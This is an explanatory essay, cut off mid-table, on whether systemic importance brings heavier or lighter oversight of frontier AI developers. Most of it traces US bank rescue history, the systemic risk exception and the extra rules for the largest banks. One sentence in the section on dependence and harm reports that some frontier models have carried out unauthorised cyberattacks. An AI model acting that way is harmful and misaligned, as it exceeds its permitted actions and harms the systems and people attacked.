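# Whether systemic importance brings heavier or lighter oversight of AI developers

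## What counts as systemic importance, and what lighter and heavier oversight mean

A firm is systemically important if its failure or misconduct would do serious harm well beyond its own owners, creditors and customers. Regulators developed the idea mainly for banks. During the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis, governments rescued large banks because they expected a collapse to drag down the rest of the economy. Legislators then put the largest banks under extra rules and closer inspection. Officials have since begun to use the same terms for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It is hard to tell whether importance will bring those companies heavier or lighter oversight, because banks have had plenty of both, and "oversight" covers several things, some of which can get heavier while others get lighter.

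### Why a bank can fail in a run

A bank lends money for years at a time, but its depositors can ask for their money back today. Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of loans and bonds, funded by $92 billion from depositors and $8 billion from shareholders. The $8 billion is its capital, which absorbs losses. If the bank loses $5 billion on bad loans, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors lose nothing. If it loses $10 billion, it owes depositors $2 billion more than its remaining assets are worth.

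A run can destroy a bank whose loans are mostly sound. The bank keeps only a little cash, so when many depositors withdraw at once, it has to sell bonds and loans at whatever price buyers offer, and the losses reduce its capital. Depositors who withdraw early get all their money, but those who wait may not, so anyone who merely suspects that others are about to withdraw has a good reason to go first.

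Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed this way in March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Together, the two sums equal about two thirds of the bank's assets at the end of 2021.

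Deposit insurance is meant to remove depositors' reason to run on a bank by promising to repay them from a public fund, up to a limit, if the bank fails. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has run the American fund since 1933, and more than 140 jurisdictions have adopted something similar, according to the FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023). The US limit was $250,000 per depositor when Silicon Valley Bank failed, as investingLive's *FDIC releases report on options for deposit insurance reform* (2023) noted, and the bank relied heavily on customers with far more than that in their accounts.

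Insuring every dollar would stop such runs, but the St. Louis Fed's *The FDIC Studies Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023) notes two drawbacks. Unlimited cover needs a much larger fund, and it increases moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Depositors with full cover have no reason to care what their bank does with the money. The FDIC preferred to raise the limit only for the accounts that businesses use for payments. FDIC staff explain that the agency also treats capital requirements and supervision as ways to contain the moral hazard that insurance creates. Banks therefore accept inspection in return for a public guarantee of part of their debts. No public fund stands behind an AI developer, so the case for overseeing one has to rest on something else.

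### What a supervisor adds to a rule

A rule sets a minimum, such as a ratio of capital to assets, and a bank can meet it on the reporting date while heading for trouble. Supervision adds examiners, who read the bank's internal papers, question its managers, judge whether its plans make sense, and press for changes before it breaches any required ratio. Examiners need judgment and must be willing to displease powerful people.

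The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised Silicon Valley Bank, mainly blamed the bank's managers but conceded that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". Its review described a culture in which supervisors were unwilling to be hard on managers even when they saw problems growing, a finding that CBS News highlighted in *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself*.

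Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule or impose a sanction that the law allows or requires. It can be sensible, since a bank that is short of capital may recover if it has another year, and closing it at once may cost more than waiting. It can also let hidden losses grow. Forbearance differs from overlooking a danger because the regulator sees the danger and chooses not to act. The Silicon Valley Bank review describes instances of both.

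### Two readings of banking history

On one reading, systemic importance brings rescue and leniency. Officials can promise in calm times to let a large bank fail, but when it is about to fail, a rescue looks cheap compared with the damage the failure would do to everybody. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, told a congressional commission in 2010 that the cost to the economy of a disorderly failure greatly outweighs the cost of avoiding it, in testimony quoted by Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). US authorities had rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, as early as 1984. In 2008 they rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, then the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, then the insurer AIG, and finally Wall Street at large. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a campaigning document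 that sets out this sequence, calls the terms extremely favourable to the companies.

Creditors who expect a big bank to be rescued lend to it at lower interest rates, so the bank grows and the next rescue becomes harder to refuse. Fear of the bank failing can also soften ordinary enforcement, because a heavy fine or a public order might itself frighten depositors into a run. An official who finds a violation at a fragile and important bank therefore has a motive to deal with it quietly.

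Help of this kind need not involve money. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, an opinion article by Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, borrows the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which are cash and credit guarantees, and covert bailouts, which prop a firm up through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. The distinction is useful, but the covert category is easy to stretch because almost any deregulation helps somebody. A critic who alleges a covert bailout still has to show that the firm was in distress and that officials meant to save it.

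On the other reading, the same facts lead to heavier oversight. If a bank's failure would hurt everybody, legislators have a reason to make failure less likely, and voters who have just paid for one rescue have a reason to insist on it. After 2008, US authorities required the largest banks to hold extra loss-absorbing funds from shareholders (a capital surcharge), to write a plan for winding the bank up without a public rescue (a resolution plan), and to accept stricter rules and closer examination than their smaller competitors. The best argument for expecting this pattern is again the insurance bargain, since a government that knows it may have to step in has good reason to limit the risks it takes on.

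The two readings are compatible. A bank can carry a surcharge for ten years and still get a rescue in the week it fails. Officials can also misjudge which banks are important. Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021 without coming under heightened standards, and its collapse then shook other banks. Shearman's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* lists among its lessons that smaller banks can spread contagion even when they have few connections to other institutions and provide no critical service.

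### Dependence and harm

A firm can be systemically important because others depend on its survival. When a bank closes, employers cannot reach their payroll money, borrowers lose their credit lines, and depositors at similar banks start to worry about their own money. A firm can also be systemically important because its activity can cause widespread harm even while the firm is thriving. For example, a profitable chemical works upriver from a city can poison the city's water.

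Legislators worry about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly because of the harm those models could do. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse, and many people and firms may use the same one, so a flaw or dangerous ability is present wherever the model is used. Frontier models now solve complex, multi-step problems on their own, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). All of this can happen without the developer losing any money.

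Legislators built banking law mainly around the economy's dependence on banks, while AI law began with concern about harm. Capital requirements, deposit insurance and resolution plans are meant to keep banks running or let them fail in an orderly way. The division is rough, since banks also face conduct rules, such as those against money laundering. The European Union's AI Act, the most developed example of AI law, defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities, its reach and the damage that could spread from it, without considering its developer's solvency.

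The remedies therefore differ. More capital, meaning more shareholders' money to absorb losses, might have protected Silicon Valley Bank, but it would do little to keep an AI model out of an attacker's hands. A regulator can stop a harmful model by ordering its withdrawal, whereas the sudden closure of a bank that others depend on is the disaster regulators are trying to prevent.

The hard case is a firm that is important in both ways. If hospitals, ministries and banks come to run on one developer's model, ordering it switched off to protect the people it might hurt would also harm the people who rely on it. The regulator would then have much the same reason to be lenient as the supervisor of a fragile bank.

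In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, written when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht gives three reasons the company seemed too big to fail: the stock market relied on AI shares, OpenAI had many deals with companies and foreign governments, and AI was becoming more valuable as an economic and strategic input. He thinks this impression helps OpenAI more than an actual bailout would, because it reassures investors and makes politicians slow to withdraw favourable policies.

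Leicht also doubts that a bailout would come. He argues that governments rescue firms for jobs or strategic value, as with the carmakers in 2008 and 2009 and the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and other firms could take over its data centres and staff. He adds that AI is unpopular with voters. These are decent reasons to doubt a cash rescue, but weaker reasons to doubt lenient oversight, which costs nothing up front and which few voters would notice.

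### "Too big to fail" reaches AI

On 4 August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, told a conference that the scale of AI investment called for comparison with earlier episodes that could have created "a systemic problem". CNA's *Fed's Schmid says finances around AI buildout merit watching* reports that he then asked, "is this industry becoming another too big to fail?" CNA's *Fed's Schmid* reports that he asked again in September, this time about an AI "ecosystem" of firms and contracts.

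Schmid was asking about an industry, which matters because chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers invest in one another, so trouble at one can spread to the rest. The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big* explains these links and puts large technology companies' AI spending commitments at nearly $2.4 trillion. Schmid reached no conclusion, and central bankers routinely ask whether something is systemic.

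Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, took a firmer line on 19 November, writing that "No AI company is too big to fail" and calling on Congress to rule out a taxpayer-funded bailout (Schiff, 2026). He also planned a Senate resolution to that effect, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). House Democrats had introduced a similar resolution on 29 October, which is non-binding (Townhall, *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message*, 2026). In the draft text, Casar (2026) asks Congress to refuse failing AI companies both additional funds and "exceptional regulatory support", so the request covers regulatory leniency as well as money.

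Schiff is stating what Congress should do, and the argument from rescue history, that promises made in good times are hard to keep, applies directly to his statement. He and Schmid both worry about dependence, the kind of importance that concerns banking regulators, while most AI law deals with harm. Planners at the Federal Reserve are considering both. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, has staff preparing for AI outcomes that range from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure, as Pringle reported in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (2026).

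### Five questions about oversight

"Heavier" and "lighter" mean little unless it is clear which part of oversight they describe. Five questions distinguish these parts, for a bank or an AI developer.

| Question | Lighter | Heavier |
|---|---|---|
| What duties exist on paper? | The same law as for any firm, or voluntary pledges | Extra duties for important firms |
| How closely do officials check compliance? | They rely on what the firm reports | Examiners or outside auditors look inside the firm |
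| What sanctions do officials impose? | Forbearance, private warnings | Fines, orders to change, loss of permission to operate |
| Who pays when things go wrong? | Taxpayers, other firms or the victims | The firm's owners and creditors |
| Do the rules last? | Officials loosen them after a few years | They outlive the crisis and the government that made them |

Extra duties can apply to a firm in three ways. A threshold is a number above which the duties apply, set for example on a bank's assets or on the computation used to train a model. A designation is an official decision that a named firm or model belongs to a class with extra duties. A licence or charter is permission the firm must have to carry on the activity at all. In September 2026 the heads of the leading US developers signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. As AP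 notes, the accord is voluntary. It would be strong on checking if the companies follow through, but weak on duties and sanctions.

Who bears a firm's losses is a less obvious measure of oversight than the others, since a rescue is not a rule, but losing money is the ordinary penalty for running a firm badly, and a rescue removes that penalty. When a bank fails, its shareholders lose money first. Uninsured depositors may lose next, and FDIC staff note that runs by those depositors push losses onto the insurance fund and other market participants. When an AI system does damage, the victims bear the cost unless the law makes the developer pay. On 12 November 2026 the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, a step that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer interpret as protecting AI developers.

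Oversight can also weaken while the wording of the rules stays the same. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote in the review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure that a shift in the stance of supervisory policy had impeded supervision by reducing standards. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, counts this among the review's most interesting conclusions, which it also finds the most nebulous. A change of stance is much harder to trace than the repeal of a law, and anyone who judges oversight only by the statutes will miss it.

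## The systemic risk exception in US bank failures, 1984 to 2023

Since 1991, US law has included a procedure for protecting a failed bank's creditors when their losses might endanger the financial system. Congress created it after a decade in which the FDIC made such decisions with few constraints, most famously at Continental Illinois.

### Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the United States, with about $40 billion in assets. It had lent heavily to oil and gas companies and lost money when energy prices fell. State law kept it from building a branch network, so it had few ordinary savers and relied on large short-term deposits from companies, other banks and foreign investors. Deposit insurance, then capped at $100,000 per depositor, covered only about a tenth of its deposits. In May 1984, rumours that the bank was insolvent set off a run that began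 among foreign depositors.

The FDIC and a group of large banks put $2 billion of capital into Continental Illinois, the Federal Reserve lent to it, and the FDIC promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, whatever the size of the claim. After no buyer made an acceptable offer, a permanent plan was agreed in July 1984. The FDIC took over billions of dollars of bad loans, put $1 billion into the parent company in return for 80% ownership, and replaced the top managers. The old shareholders ended up with almost nothing, but the parent company's bondholders, who were uninsured, got all their money back. The rescue eventually cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

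Officials defended the 1984 rescue of Continental Illinois by pointing to the roughly 2,300 smaller banks that kept money there, some of which had deposited more than their entire capital. A congressional inquiry later estimated that a loss of ten cents on the dollar would have bankrupted none of them. The estimate did not account for possible runs on other large banks, which regulators also feared.

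In September 1984 Todd Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, whose agency charters national banks, told a House committee that the government would not let the 11 largest banks fail. Stewart McKinney, a Connecticut congressman, replied that this created a new kind of bank, one "too big to fail". Conover's list had no basis in statute. Unlike a systemic designation, it gave the banks protection without extra duties.

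### What Congress changed in 1991

Continental was one of many costly failures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), forbearance in the 1980s often added to the losses. In some cases the FDIC also gave money or guarantees to a bank that stayed in business, a practice called open bank assistance. Congress responded with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA).

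One part of the act, prompt corrective action, limits delay by tying the supervisor's response to a bank's capital. Supervisors sort banks into five levels using several ratios, the simplest of which compares capital with total assets.

| Level | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs FDIC permission to take deposits through brokers |
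| Undercapitalised | 3% to 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Supervisor can force a sale of shares or a merger, and limits managers' pay |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Supervisor must normally close the bank within 90 days |

Forbearance becomes harder at each lower capital level, but only if the capital ratio reflects the bank's problems. Wachovia and Citigroup both reported that they were well capitalised when officials decided to save them in 2008, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010). Silicon Valley Bank also counted as well capitalised before it failed in 2023, because the rules let it leave out most of the fall in its bonds' value when calculating its capital.

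When a bank fails, the least-cost test requires the FDIC to compare the present-value costs of the available methods of resolving the failure and choose the one that costs the insurance fund least. The FDIC may not protect uninsured depositors or other creditors if doing so would increase the fund's loss.

Suppose a failed bank owes its depositors $100 billion, of which $40 billion is insured, and its assets will sell for $90 billion. If the FDIC pays only the insured depositors, it takes over their claim on the assets and shares the proceeds with the uninsured depositors, and both recover 90 cents on the dollar. The insurance fund loses $4 billion and the uninsured depositors lose $6 billion. Repaying everybody in full would cost the fund $10 billion, so the least-cost test rules that out. But if another bank wants the customers enough to take on all the deposits at a cost to the fund of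 less than $4 billion, the FDIC must choose that bid over a payout, and the uninsured depositors avoid a loss without any special decision by the government.

The systemic risk exception allows the FDIC to repay everybody even when no such buyer appears. The GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) sets out the steps. At least two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary must consult the President, then determine that following the least-cost rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that departing from it would avoid or reduce the harm. The Secretary must document the decision and notify the relevant committees of Congress (within three days, according to the Congressional Research Service). The GAO must review every determination and report to Congress.

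The FDIC must also recover any loss from the banking industry through a special assessment, a charge on top of ordinary insurance premiums. The original law allowed it to charge only insured banks. In May 2009 Congress allowed it to charge the holding companies that own them as well, and told it to consider who had benefited from the rescue.

Even with the exception, these rules were stricter than the ones that allowed the Continental rescue. In 1984 the FDIC's board could decide by itself to keep a bank open after finding it essential to its community, and cost was one of several considerations.

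### Wachovia, Citigroup and the debt guarantees, 2008 to 2009

Nobody used the exception for almost 17 years. On 29 September 2008 the Treasury Secretary invoked it for Wachovia, the fourth-largest US banking organisation. Wachovia had lost more than $9 billion in the first half of the year and was about to run out of cash.

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve expected that a least-cost resolution of Wachovia would cost the insurance fund nothing. The losses would have fallen on the bank's subordinated debtholders and foreign depositors, and possibly on its senior noteholders. Officials had just seen creditors of Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, take heavy losses under the least-cost rule, and they feared that a repeat would frighten lenders away from other banks. This first use of the exception therefore put the insurance fund at risk to protect investors it did not insure.

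Under the deal, Citigroup would buy Wachovia's banking business and bear the first $42 billion of losses on a $312 billion pool of loans. The FDIC would bear any further losses in return for $12 billion of preferred stock and warrants. A few days later Wells Fargo offered to buy all of Wachovia without public help, and the FDIC never paid anything. Treasury and FDIC officials told GAO they considered it a success that Wachovia had been able to open on the Monday morning.

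The second use, on 14 October, covered the whole industry. Banks had become reluctant to lend to one another, and other governments had already announced guarantees for their own banks. The FDIC's Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program guaranteed newly issued bank debt and fully insured accounts that paid no interest, such as those businesses use for payroll. Banks and their holding companies raised more than $600 billion of guaranteed debt. By the end of 2009 the FDIC had collected $11.0 billion in fees and surcharges and faced claims of $6.6 billion. All but $2 million of those claims came from the account guarantee, which had brought in $639 million.

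Fees on guaranteed borrowing, most of it by the largest institutions, in effect covered the deposit losses at small banks that failed. The FDIC considered the two halves of the program together and levied no special assessment. The big banks may still have received a subsidy. Some market observers quoted by GAO estimated that the guarantee cut the cost of certain debt issues by more than 140 basis points (1.4 percentage points), at a time when many lenders would not lend to banks at all.

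The legal basis was also weak. The statute could be read to allow help only to particular banks with particular problems, but the agencies had used it for healthy banks, parent companies and other affiliates. The agencies conceded that Congress could have drafted the provision more clearly. GAO found some support for their interpretation but raised several questions about it, and no court had ruled on the matter.

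Citigroup was next. Its share price fell from over $14 to below $4 during November 2008, and officials expected large withdrawals, including from more than $500 billion of foreign deposits. The Federal Reserve estimated that the most exposed banking organisation would lose only about 2.6% of its core capital if Citigroup failed. As with Continental, direct losses at other banks were a modest part of the danger. Officials worried more that payment and derivatives markets would seize up and that investors would conclude no large US bank was safe.

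On 23 November 2008 the government announced that it would share losses on about $300 billion of Citigroup's assets. Citigroup would bear the first $39.5 billion of losses, about 13% of the pool, and a tenth of anything beyond that. The Treasury would pay up to $5 billion of the remainder and the FDIC up to $10 billion, with a Federal Reserve loan available after that. In return for the guarantee, the Treasury and the FDIC received about $7 billion of preferred stock, and Citigroup accepted limits on dividends and executive pay. By September 2009 Citigroup had recorded losses of $5.3 billion on the pool, and the parties cancelled the guarantee that December without any payout. Separately, Citigroup received $45 billion of capital from the Treasury's crisis fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program.

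On 16 January 2009 officials announced a similar guarantee on up to $118 billion of Bank of America's assets, but they never signed a final agreement. In September the bank paid $425 million to cancel it. The fee acknowledged that the announcement alone had been valuable, because creditors had learned from it that the government stood behind the bank. Yet the Treasury Secretary had made no determination, so the duties to document the decision, notify Congress and submit to an audit never applied. GAO called such announcements de facto determinations and asked Congress to consider requiring the Treasury to explain why it had not made a formal one. The duties also did not apply to a planned program to guarantee financing for buyers of banks' troubled loans, which never got past a pilot.

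Official counts of the exception differ. GAO lists three determinations in 2008 and 2009, while the Congressional Research Service lists five uses because it includes Bank of America and the loan scheme. Of the five, only the account guarantee lost money.

### The limits added in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, restricted the exception to banks that the FDIC has taken over as receiver. None of the five uses in 2008 and 2009 had involved such a bank. The FDIC can no longer use the exception to support the whole industry or to guarantee the assets of a bank that stays open under its existing owners, as it did for Citigroup. The act created a separate authority for future debt guarantee programmes. It also gave the FDIC temporary power to insure business accounts without limit, which Congress let expire.

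Citigroup's shareholders kept their shares, though the government's capital diluted them. Under the 2010 rule, a bank has to fail before officials can use the exception, and its shareholders are last in line for whatever its assets bring. Officials can still protect uninsured depositors and other creditors of a closed bank, and they next used that power in 2023.

### March 2023

When California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, the FDIC at first moved only the insured deposits to a temporary bank. That left the uninsured deposits, about 88% of the total, at risk. On Sunday New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which served property investors, private equity firms and digital asset companies. About 67% of its deposits were uninsured. The same day Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen invoked the systemic risk exception for both banks, on the unanimous recommendation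 of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards.

These were the 16th and 29th largest banks in the country, and few people had thought of either as too big to fail. The agencies argued, according to GAO's reconstruction from their papers, that if uninsured depositors lost money at these two banks, uninsured depositors elsewhere would withdraw their money. Banks that lost deposits would have to borrow at higher cost and would lend less, and businesses whose accounts were frozen would miss payrolls. Investors would then mark down every bank of the same type, and the damage would spread to the wider economy.

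The agencies had some direct evidence. On the Friday, several other banks with many uninsured deposits were struggling to meet withdrawals, and corporate customers were among those moving money. Regional bank shares had their worst week since 2009. Treasury staff also consulted asset managers, venture capital representatives, banks in a similar position and a trade association that came to discuss losses for uninsured depositors. Some of these people stood to gain from a rescue, but they also knew more than anyone else that weekend about which companies could not pay their staff.

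The FDIC moved all the deposits, an estimated $119 billion at Silicon Valley Bank and $88.6 billion at Signature, into temporary banks it ran until it found buyers. Every depositor kept full access. Shareholders and the banks' own debt holders were not protected. If the FDIC's later cost estimate of $16.7 billion is right, the uninsured depositors would otherwise have lost about ten cents on the dollar on average. Many firms could have survived such a loss. Officials had more reason to worry about how long depositors would wait for their money and how depositors at other banks would react.

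It is hard to establish whether the exception stopped a wider run. GAO concluded that the FDIC's actions probably helped, since withdrawals from banks outside the largest 25 slowed within a week and stabilised in the next. But on the same Sunday the Federal Reserve announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered banks loans of up to a year so that they could meet withdrawals without selling bonds at a loss. GAO could not separate the effects of the two measures. Confidence did not return at once, since the cost of insuring against default by similar regional banks kept rising until the end of March. Some of GAO's figures also suggest that the crisis was milder than officials feared. Financial conditions overall stayed looser than their average since 1971, and expected stock market volatility jumped less than it had several times in 2022.

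The Congressional Research Service fairly summarises the sceptics' argument that two mid-sized banks alone posed little risk to the economy and that other banks might have met their own withdrawals without help. But officials had one weekend to decide, and wrongly refusing the exception could have cost far more than $16.7 billion.

### Why First Republic needed no exception

First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy customers, had a similar weakness. It lost about $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter of 2023, nearly all in March, even though 11 large banks deposited $30 billion there to steady it. When California's regulator closed it on 1 May, it had about $229 billion in assets, more than Silicon Valley Bank had held at the end of 2022.

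The FDIC nevertheless stayed within the least-cost rule. It had weeks to find bidders, and JPMorgan Chase offered to take all the deposits, insured and uninsured, along with nearly all the assets. The FDIC judged this the cheapest option for the fund, at an initial estimate of about $13 billion. As in the worked example above, the buyer's bid protected the uninsured depositors as a side effect.

The outcome for those depositors was the same as at Silicon Valley Bank, but the procedure was different. The Treasury Secretary made no determination, so GAO had none to review, and the ordinary insurance fund, rather than a special charge, covered the loss. A count of formal uses of the exception therefore understates how often uninsured creditors of large banks escape losses. The sale also made the largest US bank larger. The least-cost rule can add to concentration in this way because a very large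 competitor may be able to make the bid that costs the insurance fund least.

### Who paid for 2023

The FDIC has revised its estimate of the cost of protecting uninsured depositors several times, because it only learns the true loss as it sells the failed banks' assets. In April 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024) gave the FDIC's projection as $16.3 billion. The FDIC later put the cost as of March 2024 at $19.2 billion, out of a total loss of $22.5 billion on the two failures. By September 2025 the estimate had fallen to $16.7 billion, according to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), which amended the charge on banks.

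The FDIC adopted the original rule in November 2023. It sets the charge at 3.36 basis points (0.0336%) a quarter for eight quarters, or about 13.4 basis points a year (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The charge applies to a bank's uninsured deposits above $5 billion as of 31 December 2022, before the run. Only 114 banking organisations owed anything, and mergers later reduced them to 110, out of 4,388 insured institutions.

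A bank with $55 billion of uninsured deposits pays on $50 billion of them. At 3.36 basis points a quarter, it owes $16.8 million each quarter, or $134.4 million over eight quarters. A bank with $6 billion pays on $1 billion, which comes to $336,000 a quarter, and a bank with $5 billion pays nothing.

In a December 2025 amendment, the FDIC cut the rate for the eighth and last payment to 2.97 basis points, because eight full payments would have raised about $250 million more than the estimated loss. Travis Hill, the FDIC's acting chairman, explained in *Interim Final Rule to Amend Special Assessment Collection* (2025) that the aim was for banks to pay neither too much nor too little. For the bank with $55 billion, the last bill falls to $14.85 million and the total to $132.45 million. If the final loss is lower than the amount collected, the FDIC will reduce the banks' ordinary premiums in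 proportion to what each one paid. If it is higher, the FDIC will send one more bill.

The largest open item was a lawsuit by Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company over its own deposits at the bank, which the FDIC refused to hand over. The parent at first claimed that the systemic risk exception entitled it to full repayment, like any other depositor. Octus reported that it dropped that argument in May 2025, when the two sides agreed that the disputed sum was $1.71 billion. The FDIC's loss estimate assumed that the agency would lose the case.

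On 28 August 2026 a federal judge ruled for the FDIC, finding that the parent's managers had negligently put yield ahead of safety (Williams, 2026, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*). On 9 September an appeals court rejected another of the parent's arguments, holding that the FDIC did not need to file a claim in the parent's bankruptcy to preserve its right of set-off (Russ, 2026, *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff*). If the August ruling survives any appeal and nothing else changes, the loss falls to about $15 billion, and the bank in the example gets back roughly $13.5 million. The credits can start only in the quarter after a final, unappealable judgment.

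The creditors of the bank's parent company are among the clearest losers of 2023. The promise to protect every depositor did not, in the end, secure the parent's own money.

### Does a written exception restrain rescues?

Supporters of the written procedure can point to the votes, the audit and the repayment, of which repayment has the best record. Fees more than covered the 2008 guarantees taken together, and banks have funded the estimated cost of 2023, so taxpayers have not borne a net loss on either. But the 2023 charge probably does little to discourage risk, because the failed banks are no longer there to pay it and surviving banks pay according to the uninsured deposits they held in 2022, however well they managed them. The charge is roughly fair in that banks with many uninsured deposits had the most to gain from an end to the run. However, as the Congressional Research Service points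 out, if the law had insured all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature from the start, the two banks would have paid premiums in advance for that protection.

The required votes are a weaker restraint. Both boards recommended the exception in all five cases in 2008 and 2009, and again in 2023. Officials may have dropped other proposals because they doubted they had the votes, so this record doesn't prove that the requirement has no effect. Washington Mutual is some evidence that the exception is not automatic, since its creditors took losses days before Wachovia's were promised protection. But the boards vote over a weekend, on information gathered in a panic, and any member who votes no may be blamed for what follows.

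GAO's audit comes too late to stop the action it reviews. GAO published a preliminary review of the 2023 failures within seven weeks, but its full review of the determinations took 22 months. The audit can still lead officials to keep better records, because they know someone will read them. Section 905 of Public Law 119-101 has since widened GAO's review and requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on its own supervision. A House bill, the *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act* (2025), proposed a GAO report within 60 days of a determination and another 180 days later.

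The opposing claim is that a standing procedure leads creditors to expect a rescue and so adds to moral hazard. GAO reviewed 18 studies and interviewed four academics, and found general agreement that covering all deposits can have this effect. The studies were published between 2013 and 2023, so they are better evidence about guarantees in general than about what depositors learned from Silicon Valley Bank.

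Depositors' behaviour in the following weeks does not fit the strong version of the claim. First Republic's customers left, which they would have had no reason to do if they had taken the decision of 12 March as a promise to everybody. But the 2023 decision extended protection to banks well below the size that Conover had in mind in 1984, and the corporate treasurers who got all their money back will remember it. Regulators have tried to counter the expectation that the exception will be used again. In August 2024 they issued guidance telling certain large banks that their resolution plans must not assume its use and must explain how the FDIC could wind them up within the least-cost rule.

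The written law has most clearly affected who gets protected. Continental's bondholders escaped losses, and Citigroup's shareholders kept their stakes. In 2023 the exception protected depositors but not shareholders or bondholders. The decisive change was Dodd-Frank's requirement that a bank fail before officials can use the exception, which took away one of their most generous options before the next crisis.

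## Extra rules for the largest banks after 2008, and their partial rollback

The Dodd-Frank Act narrowed the options for rescuing a failed bank and also tried to make the largest banks less likely to fail. Section 165 orders the Federal Reserve to apply enhanced prudential supervision, meaning stricter rules and closer examination, to large bank holding companies (companies that own banks). These rules must be stricter than those for companies that pose less risk to US financial stability, and must become stricter as a company's size and riskiness increase, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the capital surcharge.

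### What a very large bank must do

A US bank with $2 billion in assets has to meet minimum capital ratios and undergo an examination every 12 to 18 months. The eight US groups that regulators class as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, face many more requirements.

The largest banks must pass stress tests. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate what each bank would lose over nine quarters in a hypothetical severe recession, then turns the projected losses into a capital requirement. Capital ratios mostly use risk-weighted assets, which count a safe government bond at zero and a business loan at up to its full value. For example, if a bank's common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, falls from 13% of risk-weighted assets to 10% in the test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5% over a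 year, its stress buffer is 3.5%. With the ordinary minimum of 4.5% and, say, a 3% surcharge for systemic importance, the bank needs 11%. A bank that falls below its total can stay open, but the rules limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

To help large banks withstand runs, liquidity rules require them to hold enough cash and easily sold bonds to cover the withdrawals expected over 30 days of stress, and to have enough stable funding to last a year. The 30-day formula assumes that companies withdraw 40% of the uninsured deposits they don't need for daily business. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw about 85% of all its deposits in two days, so the rule gives a bank time to act but doesn't guarantee that it will survive a run.

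The largest banks must also issue long-term debt that can absorb losses once the shareholders' money is gone. A G-SIB's equity and long-term debt together must equal at least 18% of its risk-weighted assets, before buffers. If a parent company has $110 billion of equity and $90 billion of such debt, and its group loses $130 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the bondholders lose $20 billion. The bondholders' remaining $70 billion can become the equity of a successor company, while the subsidiary bank keeps serving its depositors. The plan works only if the authorities are willing to impose losses on the bondholders, many of which are financial firms.

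A G-SIB also files a resolution plan, discussed below, and has examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) assigned to it all year. They attend meetings, request internal reports and compare the bank with its rivals. A small bank goes months between visits from examiners.

### How regulators score importance

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, designed the formula for the surcharge. In the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2019), five categories carry equal weight: size, interconnectedness, substitutability (how hard the bank's services would be to replace), complexity and cross-border activity. Each contains between one and three indicators. For each indicator, a supervisor divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks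 and multiplies by 10,000:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ sample total)

A bank with 3% of the total for an indicator scores 300 points on it. The category score is the average of its indicator scores, and the final score is the average of the five category scores. The committee capped the substitutability score at 500 points because it found that the category otherwise weighed too heavily on banks that dominate payments, underwriting and the safekeeping of securities. The figures below are for an invented bank.

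| Category | The bank's share of each indicator | Category score |
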